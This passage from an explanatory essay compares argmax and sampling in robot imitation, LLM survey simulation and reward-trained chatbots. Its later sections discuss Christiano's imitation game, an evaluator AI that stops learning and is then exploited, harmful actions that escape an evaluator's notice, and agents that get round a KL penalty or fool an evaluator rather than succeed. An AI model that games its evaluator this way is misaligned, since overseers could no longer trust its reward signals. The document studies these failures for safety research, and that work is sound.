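Sampling can also fail by choosing something between two options. In simple navigation tasks with two or four routes, one of Datres and colleagues' flow policies succeeded at least 99% of the time. In two harder tasks with 16 routes, the sampled policies succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time, although their samples together covered nearly every route. The network turns noise into routes smoothly, so if some noise gives a route to the left of an obstacle and other noise gives a route to the right, noise in between can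 give a route through the middle. The network has to change its output very sharply to avoid this, and common training methods discourage sharp changes.

Averaging failed completely on all of these navigation tasks. But the policies had to plan the whole route from a single image, whereas most robots take a new image every few steps. If such a robot heads for the post and drifts slightly to the left, the nearest demonstrations will all go left, so their average will too.

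Small random movements can have the same effect. In an example from *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), 128 runs start from the same point. Each step adds a little noise to a single average action, and the differences grow until some runs pass the obstacle on one side and some on the other. The paper also reports that this kind of sampling improved task completion, so not all the evidence from robots favours deterministic policies.

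A model that can sample several options may still have learned only one. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies can lose some of the demonstrated options during training, even when the data contain them in equal numbers. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) finds that trained policies often concentrate on one option per observation, and attributes this to how researchers build their datasets. If a model has learned only one option, sampling and argmax give much the same behaviour, whatever the demonstrators did. Pan and colleagues found that their models' samples formed a single cluster even where several actions would work, but we can't infer from this alone whether the demonstrators were consistent. Datres and colleagues' counts are better evidence that demonstrators were mostly consistent, at least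 in the standard tests.

### When the rule makes no difference

People doing a practical task tend to vary at a few points and act predictably in between. *MARS Policy* (2026) describes demonstrations that diverge at such points but are nearly deterministic for most of their length, and proposes a policy that adds randomness mainly where they diverge. Elsewhere, the average action, the most common action and a sampled action are roughly the same.

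Argmax and sampling will probably agree over a whole task only if the demonstrator is very consistent. If she departs from her most likely action once in 100 steps, a sampler has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a 200-step task. If she does so once in 100,000 steps, the chance is 0.2%. These departures may still be harmless. A robot arm can take a slightly different path and still reach the same cup, which is one reason the two rules can have equal success rates even when they behave differently.

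It is different when the task depends on a rare action, as Counter-Strike depends on firing.

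## Language models standing in for survey respondents and study participants

Surveys take time and money, so some researchers put survey questions to a language model and treat the output as the answers of a simulated population. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, call this silicon sampling. The demonstrator here is a whole population, so an imitator has to match both how many people give each answer and which answers occur together in the same person.

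Argmax gets the proportions of answers badly wrong. Suppose 55% of people would answer yes to a question and 45% no, and a model has learned these percentages exactly. If a researcher asks the question of 1,000 simulated people without describing them to the model, argmax returns 1,000 yeses. Sampling returns about 550, and nearly always between 520 and 580. As with the biased coins, argmax would give the same result for a 95/5 split.

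### The person who always sides with the majority

The argmax respondent isn't an average person either. Suppose a survey has ten unrelated questions, and 70% of people give the majority answer to each. The average person gives the majority answer to seven of the questions, but the argmax respondent gives it to all ten, which only about 3% of people do ($0.7^{10}\approx0.028$).

Sampling each answer separately works well for this survey because the questions are unrelated. Real opinions tend to come in clusters, and then it fails. Suppose a population consists of two camps of equal size that disagree on all ten questions, and everyone answers every question as her camp does. Each question splits 50/50. If the imitator draws each answer separately, the chance that a simulated person sides with one camp throughout is

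$$2\times0.5^{10}\approx0.2\%$$

About two-thirds of the simulated people give one camp's answer four, five or six times, which no real person does. The table compares the methods, assuming for argmax that one camp is very slightly larger.

| Method | Split on each question | People who side with one camp throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Real population | 50/50 | 100% |
| Argmax | 100/0 | 100%, all in the same camp |
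| Sampling each answer separately | 50/50 | 0.2% |
| Drawing a camp, then answering | 50/50 | 100% |

A researcher who checked the separately sampled answers one question at a time would find nothing wrong, but if she used them to study the population, she would conclude that it had no groups of people with similar views.

### Drawing the person first

One remedy is to draw a person and hold her fixed for the whole survey. In the example, the imitator tosses a coin once to choose a camp and then gives that camp's answers. The other is to draw the answers one at a time but condition each on those before it. If camp $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the population, and its members' answers vary independently around the camp's usual ones, the two remedies give every set of answers the same probability:

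$$\sum_k w_k\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid k)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Conditioning also works when people give their camp's answer only 90% of the time. A simulated person's first answer is equally likely to match either camp's. If it matches the first camp's, her second answer also does with probability 82%, and if both match, her third does with probability 89%.

Researchers usually describe a person to the model ("I am a 45-year-old woman and a strong Democrat") and then ask their questions. According to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), they typically generate answers one question at a time and reset the model after each set of prompts. Anything about the person that the description leaves out is therefore drawn again for each question. If the two camps disagreed for reasons unrelated to age, sex or party, these simulated people would be as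 inconsistent as those in the third row of the table.

### Errors that persist

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give a formal account of drawing a person first. They start from a standard model of imperfect decisions, Boltzmann rationality, in which a person is exponentially more likely to follow a trajectory $\tau$ if it brings more reward:

$$p(\tau)\propto\exp\Big\{\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big\}$$

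Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight, and a larger $\beta$ means the person's choices are closer to perfect. Under this model, each mistake is independent of earlier ones given the situation, so once we know the present situation, her past actions don't help us predict what she will do next.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to policies:

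$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ brings on average. A person draws one policy and keeps it, so if her policy contains a mistake, she repeats it. An observer can learn about her by updating the probabilities of the policies with Bayes' rule, and the prediction for her next action is an average over policies:

$$p(a_t\mid\text{past},s_t)=\int\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(\pi\mid\text{past})\,d\pi$$

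In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but she has taken route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, while the policy version predicts A.

Suppose each commuter has a usual route that she takes on 90% of days, and takes each of the other two on 5%. The usual route is B for 70% of commuters, A for 20% and C for 10%. On the first day, a commuter has a 22% chance of taking A. The chance that she takes A the next day is about 75% after one day on A, and about 90% after four. An argmax imitator would send every commuter along B every day. In the population, 13% of commuters take A four days running, but only 0.2% would do so if an imitator drew each day's route independently from the overall percentages.

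There are far too many possible policies to enumerate, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes a situation and a list of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each list corresponds to one policy. To simulate a person, they draw one list and use it in every situation.

They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. In all three kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the next action no better than chance. The policy version did almost as well as behavioural cloning from other people's games, although its only human data was what the player had done so far in that game, which lasted under three minutes. It requires knowing the player's goal, which is easy in a soup game. A survey respondent has no obvious reward to maximise, so a survey simulation has to model people from data instead.

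### Simulated voters

Argyle and colleagues based their simulated voters on real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. For each respondent, they wrote a short first-person description covering up to ten facts, including race, age, party and church attendance. They gave it to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and recorded the probability of each candidate's name coming next in the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...". *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, notes that earlier research mostly took survey answers directly from the probabilities of the first token.

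For the comparison of individual votes, any probability above 50% was counted as a vote for the Republican. This applies argmax to each person's vote after the person has been drawn from real data.

| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, survey | Individual votes matched | Matched among independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
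| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The method worked because party and ideology almost determine how most Americans vote. It matched 97% of strong partisans' votes in every election, but did little better than guessing for people who lean towards neither party.

The totals are harder to interpret. If 60% of the people who fit a description vote Republican, the 50% cut counts them all as Republican, but it also counts everyone in a group that is 40% Republican as Democratic, so the errors can cancel. Argyle and colleagues don't make clear whether they averaged GPT-3's probabilities before or after the cut. Averaging them before the cut would give the same totals as sampling, apart from chance variation.

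In a further test, without the descriptions, every simulated voter had the same probabilities and so cast the same vote, which is the 1,000-to-0 result in practice.

In another experiment, GPT-3 received a real respondent's answers to most of twelve questions and generated the missing one. At a temperature of 0.7, it answered "white" to the question about race for 97% of respondents, when 80% had given that answer, and "Hispanic" for 0.1%, when 9% had. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost argmax, it answered "white" for every respondent.

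Some of the loss at 0.7 comes from the temperature. If the model's probabilities had matched the true percentages for every respondent, a temperature of 0.7 would still have raised the white share from 80% to about 92%. The rest of the loss presumably comes from the model's own probabilities.

Argmax also exaggerates how closely answers are related. Suppose 70% of churchgoers vote Republican and 40% of everyone else does. Argmax predicts that every churchgoer votes Republican and nobody else does, which turns a moderate association into a perfect one. Argyle and colleagues measured the association between pairs of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the association in GPT-3's answers was too strong by 0.059 on average. At 0.7 and 1.0 it was too weak by about 0.03, and the errors varied half as much from pair to pair as they did at 0.001.

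However, GPT-3 more often gave answers outside the permitted options at higher sampling temperatures. Of 4,270 respondents, 2,518 had a complete set of usable answers at a temperature of 0.001, but only 1,022 did at 1.0.

### Experiments with simulated participants

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated four well-known experiments with OpenAI models. They identified each participant only by a name, such as "Ms. Huang", with surnames from five racial groups. They sampled at a temperature of 1 when the models had to write text, and read off the models' probabilities when there were two possible answers.

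In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players simulated by the largest of five models almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, as people do. If a $2 offer was likely to be accepted between a given pair of names, a $3 offer usually was too (correlations above 0.9 for offers from $1 to $4). This consistency apparently comes largely from the gender the names imply. Simulated men accepted $2 from women 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from men 20% of the time. This gap may reflect stereotypes more than differences between real people.

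They also simulated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone increasingly strong electric shocks. The model wrote what the participant did at each of 30 shock levels, and each action became part of the prompt for the next. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's study, which is close for samples of this size.

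The fourth experiment went wrong. It asks general-knowledge questions that most people have to guess at, and their guesses vary a lot. The table gives the median answer to three of the questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. The model davinci is GPT-3 before any training to follow instructions, and text-davinci-003 is a later version with such training.

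| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |

With text-davinci-003, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions in the experiment. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so the lack of variety came from the model's probabilities rather than from argmax. Argmax can have a similar effect, because it can pick out a correct answer when the wrong ones are scattered, as it did with chess blunders. The researchers suspect that training models to be more truthful reduced the variety, but OpenAI had not released enough detail for them to check.

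Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found the same uniformity on questions with no right answer. They ran 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, with about 1,000 runs of each at a temperature of 1. In six studies, nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question, leaving too little variation to analyse. These questions included whether to sacrifice one life to save five and whether to choose $50 or a kiss from a film star. The model reproduced the original result in three of the other eight studies.

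In a study by Park and colleagues, a language model described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it described itself as liberal in 99.3% of runs, so neither figure is much evidence about anyone's politics. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of such simulations, lists another study that measured a systematic bias towards whichever option was labelled "A".

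### Variety lost in training

The choice rule is responsible for missing variety if a model's answers vary at a temperature of 1 but not near 0. It isn't responsible if the variety is already missing at 1. Training and the choice rule can both reduce variety in the same study. If training turns a real 55/45 split into 99/1, then over 1,000 answers sampling gives about 990 to 10 and argmax gives 1,000 to 0.

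Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tried to find where the variety goes. They measured the gap between two sets of percentages $p$ and $q$ by their total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two sets match. Argmax scores 0.45 on the 55/45 question, even with a perfect model.

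OpenAI's GPT-4o was first asked to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A. It chose A in all 200 separate requests at a temperature of 1. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of cases.

Next they compared three smaller models before and after training to follow instructions, using five tasks of this kind. The average distance from the requested percentages rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo-2, whose developers have released the model from every stage, the distance was 0.24 before this training and rose at each of three stages, reaching 0.44. Extra training on computer code, without instructions, did not increase the distance. Reinforcement learning from human preferences also narrows output, but it can't be the only cause, because Mistral's developers describe no such stage.

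Raising the temperature barely helps. In some tests of GPT-4o, the favoured answer was over a million times as probable as the next. Restoring a 70/30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

Following stated percentages, as in these tests, is different from imitating people, so Jang and colleagues also simulated answers to 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. They put each question to 100 simulated people, described by their race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance from the real answers was 0.46. They also repeated the request 50 times for each of 100 sampled combinations of person and question, and all 50 answers were the same for 57% of the combinations.

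A real person would presumably give much the same answer if asked 50 times, so repetition isn't a fault in itself. But thousands of real people fit each of these descriptions and disagree with one another, so a model that gives one answer for all of them is imitating a single person instead of the group.

The comparison of models before and after instruction training used only the artificial tasks, so it supports, but doesn't prove, the view that this training causes the uniformity in surveys. Aher and colleagues' results also fit this view, since davinci's answers varied widely and its successor's hardly varied.

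Shuffling the order of the options and rewording the questions reduced the distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36. Park and colleagues' results suggest caution here. If a model picks "conservative" with the options in one order and "liberal" in the other, shuffling yields an even split whatever the country's politics. Jang and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found that the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans followed the real gap more closely after shuffling (a correlation of 0.68, up from 0.57), so at least some of the added variety was realistic.

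### Asking for percentages

The models often have the missing information. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o once per question what percentage of Americans would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22, less than half that of the simulated people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also 0 when two distributions are identical. Asking for percentages instead of single answers lowered the divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023.

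The model supplies the probabilities, and the researcher can sample from them with an ordinary random number generator. But the percentages for each question don't show how one person's answers go together. If she draws each answer separately, she gets muddled respondents, as in the two-camps example. She could avoid this by asking for the percentages among people who gave particular earlier answers, but that takes many more requests.

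It's also unclear how well the method works on unfamiliar questions, because results from both American surveys are public and a model may have learned them in training. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an unpublished experiment from 2010 on how Koreans buy instant noodles, which models are unlikely to have seen. The models roughly reproduced how purchases differed between the experiment's conditions but not how they varied between people. A baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition came closer to the real distribution of packs bought than any model did.

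Some models matched the average well but still did worse than this baseline. A model that always answered "two" would do the same if half of shoppers bought no packs and half bought four.

Larger samples don't make a model's answers match the human distribution. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which simulated surveys about computer security, repeated runs of the same model gave nearly identical distributions that still differed from the human ones. Training models directly on the distribution of answers in international surveys might help more. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes work in which this brought the models' answers closer to people's.

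### Simulating particular people

Simulating a particular person is harder than simulating a group, but it is clear who the demonstrator is. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes simulations of 1,052 Americans based on what each had told the researchers about themselves. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later and compared each simulation's accuracy with the participant's own consistency.

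This is a fairer standard than perfect accuracy, but it still favours argmax. The person who chooses tea 60% of the time would match her own earlier choices only 52% of the time, as would a perfect sampler. Argmax would match them 60% of the time, so it would seem to predict her choices better than she does.

The researchers also compared the whole simulated sample with the human one, using eight measures of distortion from earlier research. This can show that minority views are missing, which accuracy alone would not show.

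## Imitators trained to pass as human

In the cases so far, engineers trained a model of people's behaviour and then chose between argmax and sampling. If engineers instead reward a system for output that looks human, it may learn to give the most human-looking output every time. Sampling from it at a temperature of 1 then gives the same result as argmax, because the system puts all its probability on one output.

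### The missing entropy term

Suppose a person answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and engineers have a perfect model $p$ of her. They train an imitator that gives each answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, and they reward it with $\log p(y)$, so that common human answers earn more. In natural logarithms, A earns −0.69, B −1.20 and C −1.61. The imitator's average reward is

$$\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$$

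The imitator's average reward can't exceed its reward for the best single answer, A. Always answering A therefore gets the highest average reward, so argmax is the best policy for the imitator even though nobody chose it.

The remedy is to add the entropy of the imitator's own answers, $H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)$, which is higher when they vary more. The total is then

$$\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)+H(q)=-\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

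The last expression contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the imitator reaches the highest possible total, 0, only when $q=p$, which is sampled imitation.

| How the imitator answers (A/B/C) | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
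| 65.8% / 23.7% / 10.5% | −0.91 | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0 |
| A third each | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |

Engineers can also give the entropy a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The best imitator then has $q(y)\propto p(y)^{1/\lambda}$, which is the temperature formula with $\lambda$ as the temperature. The second row of the table is the result for $\lambda=1/2$.

If $y$ is a whole sentence or working day, the formula sharpens the probabilities of complete trajectories, so dropping the entropy term leads to whole-sequence argmax. If a translation model's most probable output is the empty string, training that reached the maximum would teach the imitator to return nothing.

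Behavioural cloning doesn't need an entropy term, because it scores the imitator on the log probability it gives to the person's answers, with an average score of $\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$. An imitator that answers A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each scores −2.31, while one that matches the person's percentages scores −1.03. The "looks human" reward averages over the imitator's answers instead, which reverses the order, with −0.71 for the near-constant imitator and −1.03 for the faithful one.

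### Arthur, Hugh and Eva

In practice, training an AI to be human-like usually relies on a judge that learns along with the imitator. The best-known version of this setup is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, adapted this idea in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a proposal for teaching an AI system to do a task in a human-like way.

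His game has three players. Hugh is a human overseer, Arthur is the AI system, and Eva, another AI system, is the evaluator. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, and Eva guesses which attempt is whose. She gets 1 and Arthur gets −1 if she is right, and the reverse if she is wrong. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass as Hugh. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but only in ways that still do the task properly.

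Leave Hugh's side of the bargain out for a moment, and suppose he answers A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time whatever Arthur does. If Arthur always answers A, Hugh gives the same answer half the time and Eva has to guess. The other half of the time, an Eva who has learned Arthur's habit knows that the A is his. She is right in 75% of rounds, and Arthur's average payoff is −0.5. In general, against an Eva who knows how often each player gives each answer, it is

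$$-\sum_{i<j}\big|\,p_i q_j-q_i p_j\,\big|$$

This is zero only if Arthur's percentages equal Hugh's. Arthur gets −0.17 at a temperature of 1/2 and 0 as a sampler, and 0 is the most anyone can get against such an opponent.

Eva can catch Arthur only if she learns across rounds, because A is an ordinary human answer in any single round. She catches him because Hugh would give ten As in a row only about one time in 1,000.

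The result also depends on which of Arthur's strategies Eva trains on. If she has just learned that Arthur always answers A, he can switch to always answering B. She then mistakes Hugh for Arthur whenever Hugh answers A, and Arthur fools her in 75% of rounds. Once she learns to associate B with Arthur, he can switch back to A and fool her in 65%. Christiano explains in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that an Eva who trains only on Arthur's current strategy could repeat this cycle indefinitely and lose each time. If the engineers stop training at any point in the cycle, they get an Arthur who always gives the same answer.

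One fix he mentions is to train each player against all the strategies that have appeared so far, weighted equally, and to reward unpredictable play. An Eva who remembers both the A phase and the B phase will treat C as a sure sign of Hugh, which gives Arthur a reason to try C. The reward for unpredictability has the same effect as the entropy term. Arthur's final strategy can be a mixture of his earlier ones. Mixing "always A", "always B" and "always C" with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% is the same as sampling from Hugh's distribution.

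### A judge that stops learning

An up-to-date Eva in effect supplies the missing entropy. If a given answer is equally likely to come from either player, the odds that it came from Hugh are $p(y)/q(y)$. Suppose the engineers pay Arthur the logarithm of these odds instead of Christiano's 1 or −1. His average reward is then

$$\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

which is the total from the table. The more often Arthur gives an answer, the more suspicious it looks to Eva and the less it earns.

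Suppose Eva stops learning after training against an early Arthur who chose evenly among the three answers. Her estimates of the chance that an answer came from Hugh stay fixed at 60% for A, 47% for B and 38% for C. Answering A earns Arthur 0.41 however often he repeats it, so he always answers A. If Eva had kept learning, the reward for A would have dropped to −0.69.

However, the answer that looks most human to a frozen judge may not be the most common human answer. If Eva is frozen against the Arthur in the second row of the table, who answered C only 10.5% of the time, C is the answer that looks most like Hugh's. Arthur then always answers C, which is Hugh's rarest answer. This is neither argmax nor sampling, and it is further from Hugh's behaviour than either.

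In Christiano's video game example, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI system can't learn to do. Eva may conclude that anyone who collects a star is human. A system trained to satisfy her may then chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the player's score by other means. If the system could collect stars, a frozen Eva would reward it for doing so at every opportunity, though the player does so only sometimes.

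Some judges are weak however long they train. Christiano compares his game to a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, in which the judge can only compute a weighted sum of measured features of the behaviour. The imitator then only has to match the demonstrator's average for each feature. In the earlier example, drivers pass a post one metre to the left or right. If sideways position is the only feature, the judge can't tell these drivers from an imitator that drives into the post. It could if the squared distance from the post were added as a second feature.

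In *Imitation and justification*, Christiano suggests a way to strengthen the judge. A system learning the board game Go could predict human moves and sample from its predictions. Alternatively, people could explain each move as they make it, and the system could learn to produce the move and explanation together, then discard the explanation. An evaluator judging the result could also use the explanations to give a low score to complicated actions that serve no purpose a person would claim to have. This should make blatantly inhuman actions rarer, but stopping Arthur from giving the same sensible move and explanation every time would require a judge who remembers earlier rounds.

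### What changes when Hugh cooperates

Hugh's role in the game is to make himself easy to imitate. In the star example, he looks at Eva's rule, stops collecting stars, and tries to score well without them. Eva then has to find another difference, and the process repeats. If Eva eventually can't tell the players apart, Arthur is doing the task, because Hugh always does it and Eva can recognise failure.

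Christiano says the resulting system can do what lies in the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, but warns that this can be smaller than it sounds. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move.

Cooperation also removes the penalty for repeating an answer. Suppose that A, B and C are all good ways to do the task and Arthur always answers A. Hugh wants to pass as Arthur, so he can switch to always answering A too. Eva can then only guess, and neither Hugh nor Arthur has any reason to vary his answers. Christiano doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his rules. The game makes Arthur match how Hugh behaves while playing, which may be very different from how Hugh behaves otherwise.

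That could be an advantage for safety. An Arthur who always gives one answer that Hugh is willing to give is more predictable than one who reproduces Hugh's full range. Christiano instead argues for safety on the grounds that no AI system in the game is rewarded for its effects on the world, and all the planning about effects happens in Hugh's head. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she will attribute it to Arthur, which gives him an incentive to avoid one. The operators can also reject any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's.

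Once the system is in use, Arthur picks each action to maximise the payoff he would expect if Eva judged it, though she seldom does. A harmful action that she can't recognise as harmful therefore carries no penalty, and it earns a reward if it resembles her idea of Hugh. Christiano notes that experiments with adversarial networks showed the need to keep the two sides roughly equal in ability. The safety argument requires at least this rough equality between Arthur and Eva.

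### Reward training and lost variety

Mode collapse occurs when a system ends up producing only a few of the kinds of output in its training data. The loop between Arthur and Eva can cause it. The term comes from adversarial training and has since become the usual name for the sameness of chatbots' answers.

Chatbot training differs from Christiano's game because the reward model is usually frozen while the chatbot learns from it. Developers commonly compensate by adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original language model $p$. With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the formula in Tan and colleagues' work on probability and quality. The KL penalty includes the entropy term, so the chatbot's outputs should keep some variety.

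How much survives depends on $\beta$. Suppose the original model splits evenly between two answers, and human raters prefer the first one 55% of the time. Under the usual way of fitting reward models, the gap in reward between the answers is $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The best policy then gives the first answer this often:

| Weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Share of the first answer |
|---|---|
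| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

At a weight of 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' own split, but at 0.05 it gives the answer they very slightly prefer 98% of the time. The training has still worked, because 98% is the correct solution to the problem the developers set.

Jang and colleagues measured losses of variety as large as these in real chatbots. Reward training didn't cause all of them, because Mistral lost variety too and its developers describe no reward stage. Supervised training already penalises missing variety, so the lack of an entropy term can't explain Mistral's loss. The example answers used in its training may have been less varied than ordinary text.

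Lost variety is easy to overlook because each answer can be good. The page *mode collapse* on the writer Gwern's website argues that users have noticed it in many forms while AI researchers and companies have largely ignored it, though the claim of neglect is less true now that several groups have measured it. The page also points out that even models without reward training end up imitating ChatGPT's narrowness, because its output is all over the internet and developers use it to train competing models.

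Sampling does not prevent this, because the narrow output is part of what the model learned to copy. Suppose a fifth of the sonnets in a new model's training data came from a chatbot that begins 90% of its sonnets with "Upon", as GPT-4 did in Yoshida's test. A perfect sampler would then begin at least 18% of its sonnets with "Upon", however rarely human poets do.

### Is sampling a kind of maximisation?

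The entropy term also settles most of a dispute on an AI safety forum about systems that search for the plan that an evaluator scores highest. Such systems tend to find plans that exploit the evaluator's flaws. One participant suggested that human brains avoid this by starting from a model of plausible plans and nudging it towards plans that would work. Others doubted that this really differed from searching for the best plan.

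The argument that the two are basically equivalent goes like this. Let $M$ be the model of plausible plans and $u$ the usefulness of a plan. Choose a distribution over plans, $\Pi$, to maximise average usefulness minus a cost for departing from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}[u]-\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\,\|\,M)$$

The solution is $\Pi\propto M e^{u}$. This is close to conditional sampling, in which we draw plans from $M$ and keep only those that succeed. Conditioning multiplies $M$ by 1 for success and 0 for failure, while this rule multiplies it by $e^u$, which is always positive. We can make the difference as small as we like by increasing the penalty for failure. For example, if 1% of plans drawn from $M$ succeed and $u$ is 10 lower for failure than for success, 99.6% of plans drawn from $\Pi$ succeed.

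The critic replied that this shows conditioning is a maximisation over distributions, not that drawing a conditional sample is a maximisation over single plans. As a counterexample, the critic compared two ways to get a 600-token essay praising a company from GPT-3. One is to sample five essays and keep the one that a classifier rates most positive. The other is to search every possible essay for the best combination of a positive rating and a high probability under GPT-3. The critic expected the sampled essay to be reasonable and the search to return "good good good good" for 600 tokens. Nobody in the exchange reports running the test, but the repetition loops in greedy decoding make the prediction easy to believe.

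The critic went further and argued that even a perfect model of language might assign the repetitive essay a higher probability than any single natural one, because there are so many natural essays that each has a tiny share of the probability. The defender answered that the counterexample had left out part of the penalty, since a KL penalty is defined only for a distribution of essays and doesn't simply measure how improbable a single essay is.

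Suppose there are $10^{30}$ equally likely natural essays, and the repetitive one has a probability of $10^{-20}$. The repetitive essay is ten billion times as probable as any natural one, so a search over single essays picks it even if the classifier rates them all equally. A sampler would produce it once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Under the KL rule, its usefulness would have to exceed that of the natural essays by about 46 units before it came up half the time. This is because the KL rule includes an entropy term, which the search omits, that favours spreading probability over all the natural essays.

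The defender's mathematics was correct, but the critic was right that it doesn't turn sampling into a search for the best single output. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that any procedure can count as maximisation if we define the score as 1 for whatever it outputs and 0 for everything else. We therefore learn little from calling sampling a maximisation unless the usual objections to maximising also apply to it.

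There is even an exact way to sample by maximising over single outputs. *A∗ Sampling*, a paper on drawing samples from complicated distributions, builds on a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. It adds a random number $g(y)$, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution, to each output's score, and takes the output with the highest total:

$$y=\arg\max_y\,\big[\log p(y)+g(y)\big]$$

The result is an exact sample from $p$. In the essay example, each natural essay starts with a score of about −69 and the repetitive one with −46. Each essay then has its own random number added to its score. The largest of the $10^{30}$ numbers added to natural essays is about 69, so the best natural essay ends up near 0 and nearly always wins. Sampling still differs from searching, because the score changes at random with every draw. But the trick shows that the word "argmax" in a piece of code is little evidence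 of how the system will behave.

The objections to maximising carry over mainly when success is rare. Picking the best of five samples makes any essay at most five times as likely, so the repetitive essay remains very unlikely. With $10^{20}$ samples it would probably turn up, and a classifier that scored it highest would select it. Exact conditioning has the same weakness. Suppose plans that merely fool the evaluator have a total probability of $10^{-20}$, and plans that really succeed have a total probability of $10^{-25}$. If the evaluator accepts only these plans, conditioning on its approval gives a fraudulent plan 99,999 times in 100,000. The essay example doesn't test this problem, because praising a company is easy and common.

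Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) raise a related problem for the KL penalty itself in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. They show theoretically that the penalty stops being a reliable control on an advanced agent when the model it refers to is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Suppose the person would never take a certain bad action, but the model, which can't be certain about her, gives it a probability of one in a million. An agent that always takes the action incurs a one-off KL penalty of $\log 10^6$, or about 13.8, so an agent that values the action at more than 13.8 will take it.

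## An imitator with a proven limit on dangerous events

A Bayesian imitator averages over every model of the demonstrator that still fits the record, so it gives some probability to actions she would never take. If a model with 1% of the weight gives a harmful act a 50% chance, the average gives it 0.5%, even if she would always refuse. More data reduces the problem, but new situations keep arising in which the models disagree and the record doesn't yet show which is right.

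In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues replace the average with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives each action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. This rule lets them prove that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely when the imitator takes over.

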